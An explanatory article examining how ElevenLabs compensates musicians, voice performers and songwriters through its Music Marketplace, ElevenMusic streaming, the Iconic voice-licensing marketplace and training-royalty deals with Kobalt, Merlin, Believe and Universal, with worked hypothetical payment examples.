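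The seller also gives up any claim to royalties from ElevenLabs or the buyer for use of the song. A café that bought the right licence could play the track every day for years, and the seller would get only a share of the original purchase price. Songwriters who belong to a collecting society, which gathers payments when music is performed or broadcast, should check their membership rules before selling. Some societies take over the right to collect this money, and members can't waive a right they no longer hold. A songwriter signed to a publisher may have the same problem.

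What the buyer gets depends on the licence. ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*, the company's guide for users, lists three standard ones:

- The Social Media License covers the buyer's own channels, including monetised videos and podcasts.
- The Paid Marketing License adds advertisements, client projects and commercial products.
- The Offline License adds events, shops and other physical venues.

Buyers can also download and remix the song as often as they like while they have a paid ElevenLabs subscription. They may not claim to own the music, or put the song or their remixes on Spotify or other music streaming services. These limits protect a seller who wants to release the same track on those services.

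The seller can delete the song at any time, and ElevenLabs will stop offering it, but anyone who has already bought a licence can keep using it. ElevenLabs' permanent licence under section 4(d) also continues, at least for users outside Europe. ElevenLabs can also remove a song from sale at any time without notice.

### How this compares with the album's promise of control

Like the album's contributors, a Marketplace seller keeps ownership of the song, at least as far as ElevenLabs is concerned. But the seller can't do most of what makes ownership valuable in a sale, such as setting the price or turning down a buyer.

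A songwriter can't stop a company they dislike from buying a Paid Marketing License, and deleting the track afterwards won't stop the advertisement. ElevenLabs does apply its general policy on prohibited uses, and the Addendum also bars buyers from using songs in the "Prohibited Industries described in the Music Terms", but the October *Music Terms* contain no such list. ElevenLabs may have moved the list to another policy. Until that is clear, a songwriter who strongly objects to gambling advertisements, for example, shouldn't rely on this protection.

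A seller on the Creator plan isn't allowed to put their own generated song in a film, but someone who buys it may be able to. According to ElevenLabs' *What usage types exist in Music Marketplace?*, Enterprise customers can use the songs they buy in line with their Enterprise licence, and the full Enterprise Music plan permits film. A studio on that plan could therefore use the song in a film, and the seller would get whatever reward ElevenLabs calculated for that purchase, with no chance to negotiate a film fee.

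This may be a reasonable arrangement for someone who produces background music in quantity. ElevenLabs finds the buyers and handles the licensing, and $5 isn't bad for a track that took ten minutes. The arrangement is a poor fit for a song the artist might want to pitch to a film company, or one with personal lyrics that would be embarrassing in an advertisement.

Patrikios is the only album contributor publicly known to have joined the Marketplace. ElevenLabs' *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative*, which names him as Patrick Jordan-Patrikios, quotes him praising the Marketplace for giving everyone access to "a global ecosystem". ElevenLabs didn't say whether he accepted the same 25% as everyone else.

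It also did not report any sales. At the March launch, Staniszewski called the earning potential for musicians "just as significant" as for voice creators, but the only payments he cited were for voices. He also said users had already generated 14 million songs, and a seller may have to compete with many of them. At five uploads a day, a single competitor could add more than 1,800 tracks a year.

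### What the ElevenMusic app pays artists

ElevenLabs pays some artists on the ElevenMusic app based on how much people listen to their songs. Earnings also depend on eligibility thresholds and platform revenue, according to a footnote in *Introducing ElevenMusic*, the company's April 2026 launch post. The footnote refers readers to ElevenLabs' "Creator Royalty Terms" for details, but these don't seem to be publicly available. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* also found that ElevenLabs hadn't disclosed the specific payout structure.

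The most detailed account comes from Christopher Wieduwilt, who writes about AI tools for musicians. To qualify for payments, according to Wieduwilt, in *How to Use ElevenMusic*, an artist needs:

- a Pro subscription to the app, at $9.99 a month or the equivalent of $7.99 a month for those who pay annually
- 11,000 lifetime streams on ElevenMusic
- 50 followers

After that, the artist's pay depends on their share of all streams on the platform. Wieduwilt isn't independent, since he disclosed in The AI Musicpreneur's *You can now earn from AI music legally* that ElevenLabs is a partner of his newsletter. But the thresholds are probably right, or were when he wrote, because a partner has little reason to invent obstacles to getting paid, and his guide includes a screenshot from the app that shows the 11,000-stream target.

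The app's Pro subscription appears to be different from the Pro plan in the *Music Terms*. ElevenLabs limits the app's plan by number of songs and its other plans by minutes, and the October table has no column for the app. An artist who makes a song in the app and wants to release it on Spotify should first find out which plan's rights apply.

Nobody outside ElevenLabs can calculate what a stream on the app is worth, because the company hasn't published the size of the pool or the total number of streams. For example, if it shared out $10,000 in a month with 10 million streams, an artist with 20,000 of them would get $20. If new songs from other users doubled the total streams, the same 20,000 would earn $10 from the same pool. This could easily happen on a service where a Pro subscriber can generate hundreds of songs a month.

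The subscription costs about $96 a year when paid annually. If ElevenMusic paid the same rate as in the Spotify example, $3,088 per million streams, an artist would need roughly 31,000 streams a year to cover it. The 11,000-stream threshold is a small financial burden, since those streams would be worth about $34 at that rate. The harder part is reaching it on a new app, since Spotify streams don't count. Wieduwilt sensibly recommends building an audience on the free tier and paying for Pro only when streams start to arrive.

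ElevenLabs counted more than 4,000 "independent and emerging artists" on the platform at the April launch. It described them as "already creating on the platform", so most were presumably users of the generator rather than acts it had signed or licensed. The count may include anyone who has published a song, since everyone who publishes a first song fills in an artist name and gets a public artist page. ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed how many of the 4,000 had reached the payment thresholds or received any money.

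Users can remix a published song by changing its genre or tempo, then publish the result as their own track. ElevenLabs says that artists can earn from both originals and remixes, but doesn't explain whether the original artist gets a share when someone else's remix becomes popular. An artist who hopes other people will remix a song has good reason to find out before publishing it.

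## Licensing a voice through the Iconic Marketplace

Performers and estates can refuse a buyer on the Iconic Marketplace, which gives them far more control than sellers have on the Music Marketplace. This right also puts nearly all the important terms into private contracts, and ElevenLabs has published the procedure but no prices.

### How a voice gets into the catalogue

ElevenLabs asks public figures, actors and other rights holders to email its partnerships team, and it chooses whom to include. Performers can't upload a voice themselves. Customers can also suggest voices. Some estates join through agencies such as CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights of dead celebrities and became a partner when the marketplace opened.

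ElevenLabs then needs recordings of the voice. The company cloned some of the first voices and synthesised others from historical or archival audio, Weatherbed reported in *ElevenLabs’ new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads*. For the comic-book writer Stan Lee it used professional recordings, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*. A living performer can record new material, but an estate may have only old films and records, which a studio or label may own. The estate should find out who has cleared them before it signs.

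A manager would want the rights holder's own agreement with ElevenLabs, which isn't public, to answer at least these questions:

- Who owns the voice model, and can ElevenLabs use it for anything besides approved projects?
- Does ElevenLabs pay for the recording or the listing, or does the performer earn nothing until a buyer signs?
- Can the performer offer the same voice through another company?
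- How can the performer leave, and does ElevenLabs then delete the model?

The toy company Hasbro licenses character voices through the marketplace and also takes requests on its own website, according to TheWrap's *Hasbro Launches AI Studio Sixth Wall for Authorized Character Licensing and Experiences*. A single performer may not have Hasbro's bargaining power, but can cite this precedent when asking for a non-exclusive license.

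Michael Caine agreed to two uses of his voice at the November 2025 launch. Companies can request it on the marketplace, and users of the ElevenReader app can have it read books, articles and PDFs to them. Caine can't realistically approve every PDF, so his permission for the app must be general. The app's earlier celebrity voices came with a filter instead of individual approval. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* reported that the estates had made sure the app wouldn't read inappropriate text in those voices. A performer offered both products should treat them as two licences, each with its own limits and pay.

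ElevenLabs announced Matthew McConaughey's arrangement alongside Caine's, but McConaughey is an investor and a customer who uses the software to produce a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice. His voice wasn't among those on offer at the launch and isn't in the current catalogue. His praise for the company therefore isn't evidence of how well the marketplace pays, and as an investor he has the same conflict of interest as Chris Lyons on the album.

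### A request for Art Garfunkel's voice

Suppose a chain of bookshops in New England wants Garfunkel's voice for a 30-second radio advertisement before Christmas.

To license Garfunkel's voice, a business, studio, agency or independent creator first chooses him from the catalogue and submits a request. ElevenLabs asks for details such as the format, purpose, audience and intended use. The request might be for one advertisement for a Christmas sale, aimed at adults and broadcast on local stations for four weeks.

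Garfunkel or his authorised representative then decides whether to go ahead. ElevenLabs lists the project's content, "brand fit" and "talent availability" among the factors. Since Garfunkel doesn't need to be in the studio, "availability" may refer to conflicts, such as an existing deal with another bookseller.

The marketplace page gives no deadline for an answer and says requests involving high-profile talent or complex uses "may take several weeks or longer", so the bookshops would be safer asking in September than in late November. AI CERTs' *Celebrity Voice Licensing* says script approval "reportedly" averages 72 hours, but it cites no source. The figure doesn't appear in ElevenLabs' launch announcements or on its marketplace page either, so it is too poorly supported to plan a campaign around.

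If Garfunkel approves, he and the chain negotiate a licence. ElevenLabs tells them to define the usage terms, territories and timeframes. It doesn't publish a standard contract, so they also have to settle who approves the script and what the chain pays. Their opening positions might look like this:

| Term | The bookshops' request | Garfunkel's counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Any advertising | One 30-second radio advertisement |
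| Territory | The whole United States | New England, plus the stations' online streams |
| Period | One year | Four weeks, ending on 24 December |
| Script approval | The general idea | The exact words and the finished audio |
| Fee | One payment for everything | One payment for the four weeks, another for any extension |

The online streams need a mention because people outside New England can listen to them. Without that mention, the chain could breach the territory clause just by using an ordinary radio station.

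Approving the exact words matters because a small change can make Garfunkel sound like a customer instead of a narrator. "Come in and browse" is harmless, but "I buy all my books here" is a possibly false personal endorsement. He should also hear the finished audio, because ElevenLabs advertises that buyers can adjust the delivery, and a sarcastic reading could spoil a line that looked fine in writing.

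Garfunkel might also want the advertisement to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated. The bookshops might want him to turn down rival booksellers until Christmas, and they would normally pay more for that.

### Who makes the audio

According to PYMNTS, the rights holder must approve the use and sign terms before anyone generates audio. This protects Garfunkel, but the bookshops commit before they hear their script in his voice. They could ask for a right to withdraw, or to pay less, if the result isn't good enough to broadcast.

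After that, someone types the script into ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software and adjusts the performance. The marketplace page doesn't make clear who does this. In one answer, ElevenLabs says it "may facilitate the project depending on the agreed terms". In another, it says customers can generate speech in the voice themselves once they have approval.

If ElevenLabs produces the advertisement, the chain receives a single audio file, but if the chain gets access to the voice, an employee could type in a second script that Garfunkel has never seen. This would presumably breach the licence, but Garfunkel would have to find out before he could act, and ElevenLabs doesn't describe any technical restriction that limits a buyer to the approved words. It would be safer for ElevenLabs or Garfunkel's own representative to generate the audio and give the chain only the finished advertisement.

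### The terms that are not public

ElevenLabs doesn't publish a fee or a minimum fee for any voice in the catalogue. It also doesn't disclose its own share, or whether it collects that share from the rights holder, the buyer or both.

The size of that share could matter as much as the fee. Suppose the bookshops pay $20,000, an invented figure, and Garfunkel's manager takes 15% of whatever reaches him. Garfunkel would end up with $15,300 if ElevenLabs kept 10% of the fee, and $8,500 if it kept half. ElevenLabs might instead charge the bookshops separately and take nothing from his fee. Before joining, a performer should ask what share ElevenLabs takes, since it is harder to negotiate once a buyer is waiting.

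In January, ElevenLabs also told artists that they could "generate recurring revenue" on the marketplace, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Garfunkel is paid once for a four-week advertisement and earns more only if the bookshops extend it or another company makes an acceptable offer. Neither the launch announcements nor the marketplace page names a company that has bought a licence, so there is no public record of how often offers arrive.

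How a licence ends is just as unclear. The contract with the bookshops can require them to stop broadcasting on 24 December, but it doesn't bind ElevenLabs unless ElevenLabs signs it too. ElevenLabs still has the voice model and presumably needs it for the next customer. If the chain had direct access to the voice, somebody also has to switch that access off. The marketplace page doesn't cover either point, or what happens to the model when a performer leaves the catalogue.

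### Two voice contracts with published terms

For scale, ElevenLabs had paid ordinary users in its Voice Library over $11 million by the time the Iconic Marketplace opened. The library had more than 10,000 voices, so the average was roughly $1,100 per voice since the payments began. Earnings probably vary widely, with a few popular voices earning most of the money.

ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) bases those payments on factors such as the number of characters of text that customers generate in a contributor's voice and the subscriptions those customers have. When a business uses the voice for an automated phone agent, the contributor gets at most $0.01 per minute of conversation.

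This payment method would suit Garfunkel badly. A 30-second script is about 75 words long, and the Voice Library would pay him the same amount for generating those words whether a station broadcast them once or 500 times. An individual licence lets him charge for the broadcasts.

The Addendum is much clearer about leaving than the marketplace page is. Contributors choose a notice period when they share a voice. If they choose 30 days and later remove the voice, customers who had already added it can keep generating speech with it for 30 days and can use the resulting audio indefinitely. A longer notice period may earn a higher rate, but a contributor can't shorten it afterwards. Illinois residents can't take part.

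A celebrity would probably want stricter terms, with access ending on a fixed date and old advertisements no longer airing. Still, unlike an outsider considering the Iconic Marketplace, a Voice Library contributor can read the exit terms before joining.

SAG-AFTRA (2024), the union for US screen and voice performers, has published a contract for voice models that offers a better structure to copy. Session fees cover the performer's recordings and the developer's right to build a model from them while the agreement lasts. The contract sets separate minimum terms for licensing the model to others, covering the performer's consent, duration and a share of revenue. The developer owns the technology, subject to the contract's restrictions. The performer works under a union employment contract, whereas ElevenLabs states in the Addendum that Voice Library contributors are not its employees.

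Union minimums would be a poor guide to what Garfunkel could charge, because advertisers pay celebrities for their fame as well as their time. But separate terms would help any performer negotiating with ElevenLabs, who can ask for one payment for the recording session, another each time a buyer takes a licence, and a date when permission to use the model ends.

### How the catalogue has changed

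The marketplace opened with 28 voices, and only four belonged to living people: Caine, Minnelli, Garfunkel and the Olympic athlete Al Joyner. The table shows the catalogue on four dates. The May lists come from ElevenLabs' *Licenza voci leggendarie* and *레전더리 보이스 라이선스*, the Italian and Korean versions of the marketplace page.

| Date | Real people | Hasbro characters | Album contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
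| November 2025 | 28 | 0 | Minnelli, Garfunkel |
| 2 May 2026 | 23 | 0 | Garfunkel, Feinstein |
| 23 May 2026 | 22 | 0 | Garfunkel, Feinstein |
| 24 November 2026 | 26 | 13 | Garfunkel, Feinstein |

The list changed more than the totals show. Only 15 of the original 28 names were still on it in November 2026. The 13 missing names include Mark Twain, Amelia Earhart, Alan Turing and every athlete, from Babe Ruth to Joyner. In May, ElevenLabs was still inviting Italian customers to license sports heroes, though none remained on the list. Albert Einstein was listed on 2 May but had been removed three weeks later.

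Newer names include David Hasselhoff, Bing Crosby, the salsa singer Celia Cruz and the Brazilian newsreader Cid Moreira. Most of the real people are dead, so an heir, an agent or a company will usually review requests.

Old lists can mislead buyers. In August 2026, PYMNTS still described Twain and Earhart as available for hire, though neither was on the May or November lists.

Minnelli is one of the 13. At the launch, the A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* treated her permission as settled. ElevenLabs had supplied a statement from Caine but not from her. She was absent by 2 May and hadn't returned by 3 December, the date of the German version, ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech mit bekannten Stimmen, offiziell lizenziert*. Neither she nor ElevenLabs has given a reason. The ban on cloning that she posted in January is an obvious possible reason, but 12 other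 voices are also gone, so it isn't safe to assume that the ban was the cause.

Of the album's 13 contributors, only Feinstein has joined the catalogue since the launch, although ElevenLabs said in January that several would.

### Hasbro and the actors behind its characters

Hasbro joined in June 2026 and now accounts for a third of the catalogue. Early reports differed on the number of Hasbro characters. Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) gave 11, and TheWrap gave 12. ElevenLabs' post about the deal listed nine as available and four, including Optimus Prime, as coming soon. All 13 are now on the marketplace page. The post's title incorrectly places them in the "Voice Library" instead of the Iconic Marketplace.

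With a character voice, the rights holder and the performer are different parties. Frank Welker has voiced Megatron, the villain of the *Transformers* series, since 1984, and Gregg Berger was the original voice of Grimlock. Hasbro brought original actors into the studio, cast new ones for the characters from the board game Clue, and combined the new recordings with archive material. Hasbro owns the characters and reviews every deal. If a bank wanted Megatron to answer its phones, Hasbro would decide, and neither Hasbro nor ElevenLabs has said that Welker could object.

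TheWrap reports that Hasbro compensates performers through a "talent participation model" and uses only authorised recordings. Hasbro hasn't published the rates or said whether actors receive a share of each licence or a single fee. Actors should try to settle these terms before the recording session, because the voice model can keep producing new lines afterwards.

### Speech, singing and "musical identity"

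So far, buyers can clearly get only speech. But in January, ElevenLabs promised musicians that companies could ask to use an artist's "voice, style, or musical identity", and it repeated the phrase in its companion post about the album.

The marketplace page now describes text to speech throughout. Its suggested uses are narration, advertising, games, audiobooks, podcasts and educational material, with no mention of songs. The May versions offered AI voices and intellectual property without specifying text to speech. ElevenLabs' offer has therefore become more precise and narrower since January.

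There is no public record of anyone buying a singing or style licence through the marketplace. Two developments come fairly close:

- The famous people who agreed to soundalikes on The Eleven Album may have licensed a singing voice, but Consequence didn't connect those tracks to the marketplace.
- Hasbro offers what it calls Behavioral Licensing, which covers how a character thinks, speaks and interacts as well as how it sounds. That is a kind of identity licence, and Hasbro is considering partners for time-limited trials. A company can therefore apply to license the personality of Mr. Potato Head, while ElevenLabs has published no equivalent for a musician.

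Suppose the bookshops want Garfunkel to sing. They can't just use Eleven Music, because its standard terms forbid users to enter an artist's name. At launch, the terms also banned imitations of a recording artist's voice that were likely to mislead people, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches*. The chain would need a special agreement with both Garfunkel and ElevenLabs.

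If the bookshops wanted a few lines of "Bridge Over Troubled Water", they would also need rights to the song. Garfunkel could approve the use of his voice but not the composition, because Paul Simon wrote it.

A licence for "style" is harder to define. US copyright doesn't protect a general musical style, so anyone may write a gentle folk song with close harmonies. A buyer would probably be paying to use Garfunkel's name or a model trained on his recordings, and the model could require his label's consent. An artist who receives an offer for their "musical identity" should ask ElevenLabs to state in the contract what the buyer can make with it.

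ElevenLabs may still offer a product for singing voices through its September 2026 agreement with Universal Music Group. Under the agreement, it is developing a platform where fans can remix songs by participating artists and have "personalized vocal experiences". ElevenLabs hasn't explained that phrase, which could mean anything from a singer adding a fan's name to a chorus to the singer performing new words. The platform will be separate from ElevenLabs' existing music products, and neither company has published what a participating singer would earn.

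## Licensing songs for AI training

In its post introducing The Eleven Album, ElevenLabs said its partnerships with the publisher Kobalt and the label group Merlin give artists and songwriters a part in AI music models and the revenue from them. They would receive that revenue as a *training royalty*, which a company pays rights holders for using their works to train a model. A songwriter could earn one without using Eleven Music. ElevenLabs hasn't published either contract, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from messages Kobalt sent its clients in August 2025.

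### Which songs qualify under the Kobalt deal

Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs is opt-in, applies worldwide and lasts two years. Billboard obtained an email to Kobalt's songwriters, and Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* drew on a client note from Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert. Neither article gives a start date. If the term began with the announcement on 5 August 2025, it will end in August 2027.

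A songwriter who opts in may still have few songs that qualify. According to Hubert's note, Kobalt has to control all the mechanical rights in the composition, meaning the rights to reproduce it, and Merlin has to have cleared the matching master recording. Suppose a Kobalt songwriter has three songs:

- They wrote the first alone, and a label that belongs to Merlin released it. It qualifies if the label also agrees.
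- They wrote the second with someone signed to another publisher. It doesn't qualify, because Kobalt controls only part of the composition.
- They wrote the third alone, but a Universal artist recorded it. It doesn't qualify either, because Merlin can't clear the master.

Hubert said that songs like the third could become eligible if ElevenLabs licensed the recordings from another partner. Universal has since become a partner, but for a separate product, and nobody has said whether that partnership makes such songs eligible. Pop hits often have several writers with different publishers, so the rule on compositions probably excludes many of Kobalt's most valuable songs.

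The famous names in early coverage are therefore weak evidence of whose songs are in the training data. Dataconomy's *ElevenLabs launches AI music tool with commercial rights* (2025) mentioned Adele and Nirvana for Merlin, and Beck and Bon Iver for Kobalt. Those names come from the two companies' rosters, and neither company has published a list of who opted in.

Kobalt also told its writers that the model would help supply a library of production music, the ready-made background music that brands and studios license, and would make novelty songs and music for social media. Kobalt said this wasn't meant to replace the traditional uses of its writers' songs. But a songwriter who makes a living from advertising music could reasonably worry that their work would help train a cheaper competitor.

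In April 2026, ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic as a service where fans can stream and remix songs. Billboard said it was unclear whether the change would affect the payment structure. A writer who opted in during 2025 should ask Kobalt whether that consent covers the fan service.

### Limits on what the model can produce

Kobalt promised in its email that outputs would contain no lyrics, song titles or names of artists, songwriters, publishers or labels. Taken literally, this would rule out any song with words, so Kobalt presumably meant existing lyrics. It also promised "no identifiable soundalikes", and watermarking and fingerprinting to monitor use. According to Hubert's note, an outside company, chosen jointly, would also detect and block copyrighted material in the output.

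The rules for Eleven Music's users are looser in two ways. In its October 2026 *Music Terms*, ElevenLabs bans imitations of a recording artist only if they are likely to mislead people or imply an endorsement, so an obvious parody might be allowed. It also doesn't guarantee that any output carries a watermark. ElevenLabs may have accepted stricter duties in its contract with Kobalt, but only Kobalt could enforce those.

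ElevenLabs has since added a feature called Audio Reference, which makes the soundalike promise more important. Users can upload about 30 seconds of audio to guide the style, instrumentation and mood of a new track, according to the product's documentation, *Eleven Music*. The company screens each upload for copyright compliance but doesn't explain how close the result may come to a particular artist's sound.

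### How the royalty pool works

According to Kobalt's email, participants divide up a pool of royalties. The more of a writer's songs ElevenLabs trained on, compared with everyone else's, the bigger that writer's share. A source told Billboard that the payments also take account of each song's popularity on other digital platforms. The exact formula isn't public, but the description suggests something like this:

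Writer's payment = pool × (writer's works × their average weight) ÷ (all works × their average weight)

Each song has a weight that rises with its popularity. As a hypothetical example, suppose the pool is $1 million and ElevenLabs trains on 100,000 songs with an average weight of 1, making 100,000 shares in total. A writer with 50 songs of weight 1 would have 50 shares and earn $500, or $10 a song. If those 50 songs each had a weight of 3 and the average across all songs were still 1, the writer would have 150 shares and earn $1,500.

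The payment changes quickly with the other numbers:

| Pool | Works used in training | Writer's works used | Writer's average weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 1 | $500 |
| $1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 3 | $1,500 |
| $100,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 3 | $150 |
| $1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 3 | $150 |
| $1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 3 | $300 |

The size of the pool, the weights and the total number of works are unpublished, so a writer who received $150 couldn't tell whether the pool was small or the number of works was large. Billboard's source declined to say how Kobalt measures popularity. Writers also may not know how many of the songs they offered ElevenLabs actually used.

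It's also unclear how ElevenLabs funds the pool. A fixed annual sum would be predictable, while a percentage of revenue would depend on ElevenLabs' prices. When ElevenLabs released a new model in May 2026, it cut its music prices by up to 50% for developers and up to 40% for some other customers, according to its *Introducing Music v2*. Under a percentage deal, such a cut would shrink the pool unless customers generated much more music.

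A rough calculation suggests that $1 million may be too high. If ElevenLabs paid 10% of its music revenue into the pool (the 10% is also an invented figure), it would need $10 million in music revenue to reach that amount. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* gives a developer price of $0.15 a minute. At that price, customers would have to generate about 67 million minutes, or 22 million three-minute songs. ElevenLabs had counted 14 million songs in total by March 2026, and many of those presumably came from the Free plan.

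Popularity is also an odd measure of what a song contributed to a model. An obscure recording could influence thousands of generated tracks and still earn less than a hit that influenced none. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes an alternative from STIM, a Swedish collecting society. It set up a licence alongside technology from the start-up Sureel that calculates how much a training song influenced a model's output. This would be fairer if the calculation is accurate, but songwriters would find it just as hard to check.

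### Equal terms for songwriters and labels

Kobalt negotiated an unusually good split for songwriters. Music Business Worldwide reported that publishing and recorded music would each receive about half of the royalties, whereas publishing typically gets about 25% in streaming. Kobalt would take its own share out of the publishing half.

The contract also has a "most favoured nation" clause. If a record company negotiates better terms with ElevenLabs, Kobalt's terms automatically improve to match. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that this might make a deal with ElevenLabs less attractive to large labels used to receiving more than publishers.

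Neither provision sets a minimum payment, so half of a small pool can be worth less than a quarter of a large one. If the $1 million in the example had to cover both recordings and compositions, the writer's $500 would fall to $250. Before opting in, a songwriter would benefit from asking Kobalt what an average song has earned so far, how many works share the pool, and whether Kobalt can audit ElevenLabs' figures.

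### What is known about Merlin and Believe

Less is known about Merlin's contract. A source told Billboard that its safeguards and payment structure resemble Kobalt's, and all of Merlin's deals are opt-in. Billboard had reported little more eight months later.

An artist's label may make the choice to opt in, and the money also goes through the label. In its August 2025 press release for Eleven Music, ElevenLabs (2025) described Merlin as an organisation that funds itself with a 1.5% administration fee. If a band's recordings earned $500, Merlin would pass on $492.50 to the label. A band whose contract gives it 20% of such income would get $98.50, and one with an equal split would get $246.25. A band with an older contract should check whether it covers training income.

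Believe, which owns TuneCore, confirmed its ElevenLabs licence in April 2026. At the time, its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* that AI platforms need to "compensate artists fairly for training", but he didn't give a rate.

On its AI & Data Protection Program page, TuneCore describes the ElevenLabs deal as a licence to train on recordings, with compensation for participating catalogues. It adds that there is "no attributable consumer-facing activation today", which seems to mean that ElevenLabs doesn't yet offer the public anything linked to a particular TuneCore artist. TuneCore publishes no payment figures.

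According to TuneCore's help page, artists who join the programme allow the company to include their eligible music in training deals. They get a 20-day review period only when a new deal involves AI content that people could associate with them, such as remixes or voice imitations. Deals for general training have no review period.

TuneCore says artists can leave the Udio deal while staying in the programme, but lists no equivalent option for ElevenLabs. Elsewhere it says artists can opt out of selected opportunities at any time, though it's unclear whether these include ElevenLabs. When an artist opts out, TuneCore tells the AI company to stop future use where applicable. It doesn't promise that the company will remove the music's influence from models already trained. Joining doesn't guarantee income either, because the AI company may not select the artist's music.

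### Was the album's model "fully trained on licensed music"?

Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs made this claim to NBC News when the album came out, adding that "we didn't steal or take any music". The Kobalt and Merlin deals make the claim sound stronger than it is, because ElevenLabs probably didn't use songs from those deals to train the model behind the album.

In the August 2025 press release, ElevenLabs said Kobalt and Merlin's artists would participate in Eleven Music Pro, "a subsequent model" due in the following months. It had developed the first model with other partners. Billboard also reported that the Pro model, rather than the basic version, would use works from Kobalt and Merlin. Music Business Worldwide understood that ElevenLabs had trained the basic version on production music.

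The album's tracks most likely came from that first generation, Music v1, though the album announcement names only "Eleven Music". ElevenLabs' terms for v1 were in force when it released the album in January 2026, and AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenLabs Music v2* dates the next generation to 26 May. However, ElevenLabs could have given the contributors early access to an unreleased model. Its v1 terms also cover updates such as v1.5, which it could have trained on additional music.

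SourceAudio, a licensing platform that hosts production music and songs from independent labels, probably supplied at least some of the training data for v1. According to Jaybirdcom's *Billboard The Deals*, SourceAudio agreed to be ElevenLabs' preferred music licensing partner and offered it millions of pre-cleared songs for training. ElevenLabs had also signed a deal with Landr, a music production and distribution platform. Neither ElevenLabs nor its partners have published a list of the works it used.

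Noel's claim could therefore be true even if the model was trained on no Kobalt or Merlin songs, because production music is also licensed if its owners agreed to the training. But in January ElevenLabs was promoting the album by citing deals that had probably played no part in making it. An artist would be wrong to take those deals as proof that Kobalt's songwriters were paid for the training of the album's model.

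ElevenLabs still has no public model called Eleven Music Pro. Its documentation lists v1, v2 and v2.5, and the company will remove v1 on 31 January 2027. Perhaps it released the planned Pro model as v2, but when it introduced v2, it mentioned recent licensing work with Believe and didn't name Kobalt or Merlin. The Decoder reported that ElevenLabs said it trained v2 only on licensed data, partly through Believe.

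The share Kobalt's writers receive depends on the works ElevenLabs "used to train" a model. If it hasn't used any of their songs, they earn nothing under the formula, although the contract could include an unannounced advance. Any writer who has opted in can ask Kobalt which model was trained on their songs and when.

The company's wording has also varied. In 2025 its chief executive, Staniszewski, said it was "strictly using data we have access to" (Data Phoenix, *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs*). Access doesn't imply permission, since anyone with a Spotify account has access to millions of songs. He was probably speaking loosely, because he told Bloomberg around the same time that ElevenLabs wanted its music work to be licensed.

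There is no public evidence that ElevenLabs trained its music models on unlicensed songs, but outsiders would have trouble finding any. Details of the training data behind Suno, a rival music generator, emerged when a hacker breached the company and gave files to 404 Media. In 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the hacker said Suno had scraped millions of songs and lyrics from those sites. ElevenLabs could make its licensing claim much easier to believe by letting an independent auditor compare its training files with its licences.

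### The Universal agreement

ElevenLabs and Universal Music Group announced their multi-year agreement on 10 September 2026. It begins with the fan platform, where people will be able to make remixes, mashups, new interpretations of existing tracks, and the still undefined "personalized vocal experiences". The companies will also develop audio tools for artists and songwriters.

The Universal deal would let fans work directly with recognisable songs, for example by turning a famous ballad into a dance track. Under the Kobalt deal, songs are used as training data and shouldn't be recognisable in the result. The Universal platform should therefore make it easier to count how often people use a song and pay its rights holders accordingly, but neither company has said it will do so.

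ElevenLabs and Universal said the platform would use music from "participating artists and songwriters". ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) and The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* both described this as opt-in. The companies haven't named any participants. They also haven't disclosed:

- how much Universal receives, and what share it passes on to artists and songwriters
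- whether an artist can allow remixes but refuse training or voice imitation
- whether fans can download what they make or publish it elsewhere
- what happens when an artist agrees but the song's writer, or the writer's publisher, refuses.

Staniszewski said the companies would ensure that artists and songwriters are "fairly compensated", without defining what would be fair.

The platform had no name or release date when the companies announced it. ElevenLabs still described it as "now in development" in a version of the announcement updated on 13 September. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, so Universal artists can't yet earn anything from fans using it.

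A Universal artist should also get a written right to refuse. AI Musicpreneur, summarising a Billboard investigation, concluded that label executives' public promises of opt-in don't match the labels' record contracts. A label might ask permission as a matter of policy even where the contract doesn't require it, and could later change that policy.

### Artist terms at Udio and Suno

Universal's October 2025 deal with Udio, another music generator, is the closest comparison. According to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*, artists must give permission before their recordings appear on the new platform. They can also control how their work is used, such as whether fans may imitate their voice or combine their style with someone else's. Udio pays them for training, plus further compensation. The amounts are secret, as they are at ElevenLabs, but the artists' choices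 are much clearer in the Udio deal.

Newsday reported that after the Udio deal, the company immediately stopped letting people download songs they had made, and many paying users appeared to leave. Universal may want similar limits on the ElevenLabs platform. They would protect its artists from competing remixes on Spotify, but they could also reduce the subscription revenue that pays those artists.

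Warner Music Group's deal with Suno is further along. In Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner said its artists and songwriters would share revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers. Warner at least identified the source of the money, which Kobalt didn't do in its email. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, declined to give the financial terms.

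Suno trained its v6 models on licensed Warner music and its own users' data, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. Suno also used technical lessons and user preferences from its earlier models, which are the subject of copyright lawsuits. Brody called products that artists can opt into "phase two" of the partnerships. It is therefore unclear whether the choice promised to Warner artists covers training or only those later products.

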